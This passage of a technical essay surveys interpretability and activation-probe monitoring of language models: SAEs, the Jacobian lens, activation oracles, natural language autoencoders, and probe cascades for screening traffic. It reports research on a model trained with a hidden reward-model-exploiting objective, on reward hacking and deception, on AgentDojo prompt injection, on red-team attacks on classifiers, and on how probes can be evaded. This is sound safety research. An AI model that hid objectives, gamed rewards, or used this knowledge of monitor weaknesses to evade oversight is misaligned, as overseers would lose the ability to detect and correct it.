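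Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the transcript reveals less. Another is that developers increasingly need to explain why a model misbehaved in a real incident.

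The practical standard works well for a detector. A probe for test awareness is useful if it finds cases that a careful reader of the transcript misses, even if nobody knows how the model computes the signal. The standard works less well for an explanation, since the bookshelf vector would have passed if it were judged only by whether it changed the blackmail rate.

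## Searching the record without a specific hypothesis

Developers sometimes see a model behave strangely and have no idea why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or Arabic. With no hypothesis to test, a researcher has to search the record of the model's internals for one. Every search method reduces that record to a list short enough to read, and the list may omit the cause.

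### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE converts an activation a into feature strengths z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes active features. Each column of W₂, scaled to length 1, is the direction of one feature.

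This objective doesn't measure meaning, and the penalty can favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "legal" and "French" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1 in a French contract. Two separate features have a total penalty of 2λ, but a single "French legal" feature halfway between them has a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the topics often occur together, the SAE may learn the combined feature, and its ordinary "legal" feature may then stay inactive on French contracts. The same problem can arise in SAEs that limit the number of active features, because one feature uses less of the limit than two.

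Training an SAE takes a lot of compute and data. An SAE with a million features for one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would have about 14.3 billion weights. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports a training budget of 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and 7.7 billion of fine-tuning text. Stopping training early can leave some concepts without features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an SAE with 16 million features began to develop features for a set of known concepts only after about 10 billion tokens.

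### Labelling the features

A million features are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually writes each label from the passages where the feature is most strongly active. As with RouterInterp's descriptions of experts, a second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label's score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

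The passages that activate a feature most strongly may not be typical of those it responds to. A feature might respond strongly to insulin and weakly to hundreds of other drugs, but a label based on the top 20 passages would mention only insulin. The passages used to test the label should therefore cover the feature's whole range of activation strengths and include near misses.

A label's high score can also be misleading when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and its label matches 90 percent of those tokens and 1 percent of the others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, the label is right 94.5 percent of the time. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it matches 90 tokens where the feature is active and about 10,000 where it isn't.

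### Whether SAEs are worth the expense

When researchers can already name the property they are looking for, an ordinary probe usually takes fewer resources than an SAE and is often more accurate, which is why Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE work. The best argument for SAEs is that they may reveal properties nobody thought to train a probe for.

Comparing selected features with randomly chosen ones is a simple, useful control. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains classifiers on 20 selected SAE features, on 20 active features chosen at random, and on the full activation. If the random features predict the outcome nearly as well as the selected ones, the selected features' labels explain little about the outcome.

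### The most readable part of the residual stream

The Jacobian lens, which Wang and Reid applied to recurrent states, needs neither training nor labels because its dictionary is the model's own vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it for the residual stream. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t).

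As with recurrent states, J measures the average effect of a small change, here taken over 1,000 prompts and over token t and every later token t′. The lens then scores each word in the vocabulary for a recorded activation h:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix the model itself uses to produce logits. The top words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and works less well in the earlier layers.

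The paper claims that a small part of the residual stream, which it calls the J-space, contains the concepts that the model can report and reason with. The J-space is the part of an activation that a few of the lens's word directions (usually 25 or fewer) can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this worked on 70 percent of 50 similar questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

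The lens is designed to find directions that affect the output, so changing those directions should be expected to affect it. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the hidden concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied each concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer on only 6 percent.

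This result also matters for SAEs, because a dictionary can reproduce 90 percent of the variation in the activations and still, in principle, miss the small part that determines the answer.

The lens misses routine processing. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model tracked the length of each line to decide where to break it, but no numbers appeared in the lens until a question required the count. The lens could miss a well-practised harmful behaviour in the same way. It also shows only single tokens, not the relations between them, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

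Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that there are fewer separate ideas than the 25 or so words active at once, because several words often describe the same thing. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting language models, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and found that as few as 10 prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough to build the lens. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss some important things.

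### Ranking by difference

Another way to shorten the list is to compare two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) and keep only what changed. The researcher runs the same text through both, measures every feature and sorts the features by how much they changed.

The ranking of features depends on how the researcher measures change. Suppose feature A becomes active on 22 percent of tokens instead of 20 percent, and feature B on 20 tokens in 100,000 instead of 1. Subtracting the rates puts A far ahead, but dividing them puts B first because its rate rose twentyfold. Subtraction tends to rank rare behaviour low, and division ranks rare features high even when they changed by chance, so both lists are worth reading.

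The comparison also requires a dictionary that fits both checkpoints. A crosscoder can provide one by learning a single list of features, each with one direction per model. If a feature's direction in the older model has almost no length, the feature appears to be new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways an old concept can end up at the top of the list of new ones. The sparsity penalty can shrink the older direction to zero even though the older model uses it, or the older model may represent the same concept through a combination of other features.

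Newer designs reserve part of the dictionary for differences. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, and applies the method to models with different architectures. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests a similar idea on 10 model organisms, which are models that researchers gave a known behaviour. A method succeeded if it found a feature whose strongest examples matched the behaviour and steering with that feature confirmed the match. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all 10, an earlier design with reserved features on 6, and two standard crosscoders on 5 and 4. Narrow fine-tuning produced all of these behaviours, but ordinary training probably leaves changes that are more spread out and harder to find.

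Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints of a model that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in the way its work was scored. They gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced the reply to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared among the lens's top ten. The baseline checkpoint showed almost none. The words were already common after training on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning. They became more common after reinforcement learning on coding tasks and less common after safety training.

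On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem in any checkpoint, so a comparison based on everyday conversations would have missed it. The researchers also chose the list of words knowing how the model had been trained, so the result shows that the signal was present but not that an open-ended search would have found it.

Researchers can use the same ranking to compare normal and odd transcripts from a single model. Because the transcripts contain different text, the list will also include features for their topics, lengths and formats.

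### Outliers and clusters

Outlier detection requires only a record of ordinary traffic. The researcher calculates the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values normally vary together. Each new activation a then gets the score

D² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

A high score means the activation is unusual, but in a long vector, ordinary variation can hide a large change in one direction. If DeepSeek-V3's activations followed a normal distribution, D² would average 7,168 with a standard deviation of about 120. A shift of five standard deviations along one direction adds only about 25 to D². Keeping just 50 directions would reduce the standard deviation of D² to 10 and make the shift easier to notice, provided the direction that shifted was among the 50.

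Most outliers are harmless. Rare languages, corrupted files and long tables of numbers can all produce unusual activations. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and an operator flags the most unusual 0.1 percent. Even if the 1,000 flagged conversations include 8 of the dangerous ones, the other 992 are false alarms. Flagging outliers can also miss a common problem, because behaviour that occurs in 5 percent of ordinary traffic becomes part of what counts as normal.

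Clustering groups similar activations so that a person can read a few examples from each group. The popular k-means algorithm places k centres and assigns each activation to the nearest one. It always returns k groups, even when the data contains no natural groups. The groups may reflect only language or formatting, and a few massive activations can dominate the distances.

The researcher can check the groups by repeating the clustering from different random starts, and again with the activations' largest component of variation removed. A group that disappears in either test is poor evidence of a distinct kind of behaviour, though its examples may still be worth reading.

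### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It usually starts as a copy of that model. During training, researchers give the oracle a recorded activation in place of a token's embedding, along with a question whose answer is known. For example, the activation might come from a conversation in which the original model was told to discuss quantum mechanics, and the question might be what the topic was. Once the oracle has trained on enough examples, researchers can ask it about activations for which nobody knows the answer.

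*Activation Oracles* (2025) trained its oracles on about a million examples, which took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The oracles could then be used on fine-tuned versions of the same models without further training. They read activations from one of three depths. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that feeds activations from every layer into the matching layers of the oracle.

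The oracles' answers are not very reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The paper also found that an oracle's stated confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

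A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can answer "yes" without getting that information from the activation. For questions with two possible answers, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) presents the options in both orders and averages the difference in their logits, which reduces the bias towards the option listed last.

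A negative answer is also weak evidence, because an activation may contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without being asked a question, which avoids the problem of leading questions. One model in an NLA describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

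The standard measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Learning from the summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the NLAs on five tasks with known answers. Scores generally rose during training, though on one classification task the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83 to 86 percent. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so these tests don't show that reading activations has an advantage over reading the transcript.

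The descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training didn't reduce the rate. For a text about Korean history, the NLA named a royal chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. They had no direct way to check a claim such as "the model suspects a test", which the describing model could have inferred from other information in the activation.

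Researchers can use these descriptions despite the errors, as they did when investigating the odd replies in Russian. The NLA repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. In five transcripts with different languages, the descriptions named the language of the coming reply well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had learned in training to look for a user's "real" native language. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

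NLAs are too slow to describe every token in a large record. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million. In practice, researchers have to sample tokens, so they can miss a brief signal. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each reply in the blackmail test, the NLA detected the model's awareness of the test less often than the model openly mentioned it. Training adds to the computation, with reinforcement learning for the NLA of one 27-billion-parameter model taking a day and a half on 16 H100s.

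### Automated investigators

A language model can also run the search by questioning the model under study, reading its internals and following up on what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training included synthetic documents about a fictional research paper that listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, which grade replies during training. It had then learned to exploit 47 of these biases without telling users. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the fictional paper claimed that reward models preferred it.

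The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the run, it could talk to the model, search the model's training data, look up SAE features or read NLA descriptions. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew that its odd habits exploited known biases in reward models.

Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. However, when agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the fictional paper, they did well without access to the internals, and adding an NLA didn't improve their results. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

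This NLA had an unusual advantage because it started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights contained information from those documents. It could have detected only the chocolate in the activation and filled in the objective from its weights. The Jacobian lens provides some evidence against this. In a model with the same planted objective, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even to simple arithmetic questions. Neither word appeared in a baseline model.

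The choice of layer also mattered. The output of an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but the output of one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits. An investigator using the second NLA could easily have stopped after listing the model's odd preferences.

### From candidates to a finding

A search by any method produces hypotheses that still need testing. The researcher should write down what each one predicts, check the prediction on prompts not used in the search, and then run a causal test.

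Gurnee and colleagues narrowed a large record to a set of directions they could test causally. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had fabricated a software bug. In the other, it had a professional role and hidden instructions to deceive the user. The researchers found the words whose lens readings rose most after training, kept only the words that were also on a list of terms related to ethics and reflection, and ablated the directions for those words. A language model graded the replies from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

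| Step | Fabricated bugs | Deceptive roles |
|---|---|---|
| Text searched | Last 30 tokens of 27 transcripts | Every token of 100 prompts |
| Words left after ranking and filtering | 176 | 63 |
| Dishonesty before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Dishonesty after training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained model with those words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Untrained model with those words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |

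The evidence is stronger for the fabricated bugs, where ablation removed most of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model. In the deceptive roles, ablation also made the untrained model more dishonest, so part of its effect was unrelated to the new training.

The experiment passes the causal test but not the test on fresh data, because the researchers selected the words from the same prompts they used to measure the effect of ablation. They also assumed that the important changes would concern ethics, and left out any other words that had risen. In a stricter version, they would choose the words using half of the prompts and test them on the other half. They would also ablate an equal number of words that rose just as much but have nothing to do with ethics.

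## Using internal signals to filter live traffic

An operator who already knows what to look for can run a probe on every conversation and discard the activations straight away. Google and Anthropic have both described probes that screen their models' traffic for requests about cyberattacks or weapons. Running a probe takes very little computation. The main difficulty is false alarms. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces more alerts than people can read.

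### One score per conversation

A linear probe gives one score per token. Computing that score from all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 875,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 74 billion for the model to process the token.

The operator then has to combine the token scores into one. As with pooled activations, a plain average dilutes a brief signal. In a study at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used a running average instead:

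rₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5rₜ₋₁,

where sₜ is the score of token t, between 0 and 1. The prompt's final score is the highest value r reaches.

Suppose ordinary tokens score 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 0.8. One token with a score of 0.95 raises r only to 0.5, but three in a row raise it to 0.84 and trigger the alarm. In a 10,000-token prompt, the same three tokens would raise a plain average from 0.05 to 0.0503.

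The software only has to store the current average and the highest so far. The same method can score a reply as the model writes it, so the operator can stop the reply partway. The final scores of 10 million conversations take up 20 MB at 2 bytes each.

On prompts about biological weapons, the plain-average probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the study, which used about 0.6 percent as much computation as the main model. The running-average probe did better than a classifier that used about 2 percent as much computation as the main model.

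### Very long prompts

A probe that works on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests placed in large amounts of code and on harmless prompts of the same kind that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

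| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. Suppose one harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of each ordinary token. It gets 75 percent of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.3 percent in a 900,000-token prompt.

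Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution, but a long prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly. One version of this design raised false alarms on 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that computes the weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute a window's score.

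Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times as many resources because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The team also had AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, try about 2,500 probe designs. The two they kept also relied on taking maxima.

These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Long prompts were only one difficulty, and the selected probe missed 26 percent of attacks on one of the other test sets and 42 percent on another.

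### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, including 100 of the kind the operator wants to find. A probe catches 90 percent of those and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. A slower, more accurate classifier then checks everything the probe flagged, keeping 95 percent of the true cases and 1 percent of the false alarms.

| Stage | Conversations of interest | Harmless conversations |
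|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Still flagged by the second stage | About 86 | About 1,000 |

Fewer than one in 1,000 of the probe's alarms are real. The second stage raises that share to about one in 13. Human reviewers who spend five minutes on each remaining conversation then need about 90 hours, a day's work for 11 or 12 people. Without the second stage, they would need more than 8,000 hours.

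This arrangement is called a cascade. The average compute per conversation is C₁ + fC₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute each stage uses on a conversation and f is the share of conversations that the first stage passes on. In the example, the second stage runs on only 1 percent of conversations, so the operator can use a large model there without adding much to the average.

The second stage's error rate has to be measured on conversations that the probe flagged, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. If the same things mislead both stages and the second passes on 10 percent of the probe's 100,000 false alarms, reviewers will face 10,000 of them.

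It is also hard to measure how many cases the probe misses. The 10 missed cases are spread among about 10 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about a million to find one. Operators therefore have to estimate the detection rate from test sets, which may not resemble real attacks.

The 90 percent in the example is optimistic for some tasks. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Their probe read layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. Across six datasets unlike its training data, the average AUROC was above 0.91, yet at a 1 percent false-alarm rate the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases. The best language-model classifier caught 55 percent. AUROC can be high even when the detection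 rate at a low false-alarm rate is poor, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much traffic.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade that sent the conversations nearest the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. With the stronger language models, this typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the compute. Half the examples in their test sets were high-stakes, so uncertain cases were likely to be near the median. In traffic where only one conversation in 100,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation is harmless, and the operator should instead send the language model the conversations with the highest probe scores.

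Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To measure error, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. When about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, this cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

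### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic has published figures from real traffic. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during each exchange and looks for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

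final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. To avoid this, the team averages the logits over 16 tokens to get z̄ₜ and multiplies the training loss at position t by

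wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ).

Positions that the probe scores as harmless then have little influence, so it can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, though the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so one could often correct the other's errors.

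From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real traffic without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The cascade used about one-fortieth as much computation as an earlier system that ran a Haiku-sized classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade adds roughly 1 percent to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

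The 0.05 percent refusal rate is a share of all traffic, so it doesn't measure how many flags were correct or how many harmful exchanges the system missed. On 10 million exchanges, it would mean 5,000 refusals. Anthropic describes this as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent rate of its original classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues also list 0.073 percent for the previous generation and 0.036 percent for a two-stage cascade without a probe. By those figures, the probe cut the cascade's compute to about an eighth but did not reduce refusals.

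Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new cascade. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade without a probe. This rate is lower, but the counts are too small to show that the probe made the system safer. If both systems were equally vulnerable, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts almost half the time.

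### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

An operator who promises to keep false alarms below a limit has to choose the threshold from a sample of harmless conversations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains how large the sample has to be. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless conversations. The true false-alarm rate can exceed a limit α only if none of the m came from the highest-scoring share α of harmless traffic. The chance of that is (1 − α)ᵐ, so 95 percent confidence requires

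m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm limit | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a threshold at the highest harmless score may be too high to catch much. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 100 examples and a 10 percent limit, the operator can set the threshold at the fifth-highest score.

With too few examples, the method abstains by setting the threshold to infinity, so the monitor can't raise any alarms. This happened on ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that use websites, where only 23 independent harmless examples were available. That is why the monitor raised no false alarms on that test.

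Repeated checks on one task can't count as separate examples, because the examples have to be independent. An agent may trigger a check at every step. If each check had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent over 5 checks and 40 percent over 10. The limit on false alarms should therefore apply to the whole task, with each task counting as one example.

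The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the sample. Gao tested this on AgentDojo, where an agent reads text containing planted instructions and the monitor predicts whether the agent will follow them. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent. On new cases, the false-alarm rate was 18.7 percent for an activation probe and 20.0 percent for a monitor that also used the text. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had about a 0.2 percent chance of a rate that high.

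A second AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at its 5 percent threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so these rates don't apply directly to an agent that runs once.

Activations were more useful on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5 percent, a text-only classifier caught 38 percent of cases, a probe caught 50 percent, and the two together caught 64 percent. But that limit would allow 500,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, so a service of that size could use such a filter only as the first stage of a cascade.

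### After a model update

A probe's direction depends on the model's weights, which operators change fairly often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained four kinds of probe on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models without changing the probes.

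Quantising the model lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of tests, depending on the type of quantisation. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43 to 54 percent of tests, and in about 14 percent it left the probe with an AUROC below 0.70. Personal-information probes degraded most and refusal probes least.

AUROC again understates the problem for a filter. Across all updates, the median AUROC of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024, but the median share of cases they caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

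Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which required no labelled examples and worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. These results may not hold for large commercial models, which go through much heavier retraining than these two did. After any fine-tuning, an operator should test the probe on a fixed set of labelled conversations and check the threshold on recent harmless traffic.

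### Training on synthetic conversations

Real examples of dangerous requests are scarce, so developers usually train probes on conversations that a language model has written. The earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

A probe trained on synthetic text can respond to certain words instead of the property it is meant to detect. When McKenzie and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too much on particular words. The researchers then had it generate situations first and write messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily. The finished probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency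 exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human annotators mostly agreed with the labels, which makes this less worrying.

A probe can score poorly because of its training data even when the activations contain the necessary information. In Checkervarty's tests, probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction reached an average AUROC of 0.71 when trained on 590 synthetic examples written from a general description. The same kind of probe reached 0.98 when trained on examples from the test distributions.

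McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled real conversations from the intended setting clearly improved their probes. The synthetic data was still useful when they had 256 real conversations.

For rarer behaviour, an operator may have fewer than ten real examples. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this case on spam and honesty tasks. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negative examples worked better on average than training on equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

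### Deliberate evasion

Some people who try to get past a probe will find inputs it misses. Anthropic may be right that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes are known to be vulnerable to targeted attacks. They add that these attacks often require access to the model's internals. Kramár and colleagues say their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

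A cascade doesn't remove this weakness, because a conversation that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. Tests with old attacks are also weak evidence of how well a probe will work once people start targeting it. The attacks in the earlier study by Cunningham and colleagues, for example, came from testers who were trying to break a different system. Anthropic's later tests are better evidence because people attacked the cascade itself, but those tests covered only eight target questions, all about weapons.
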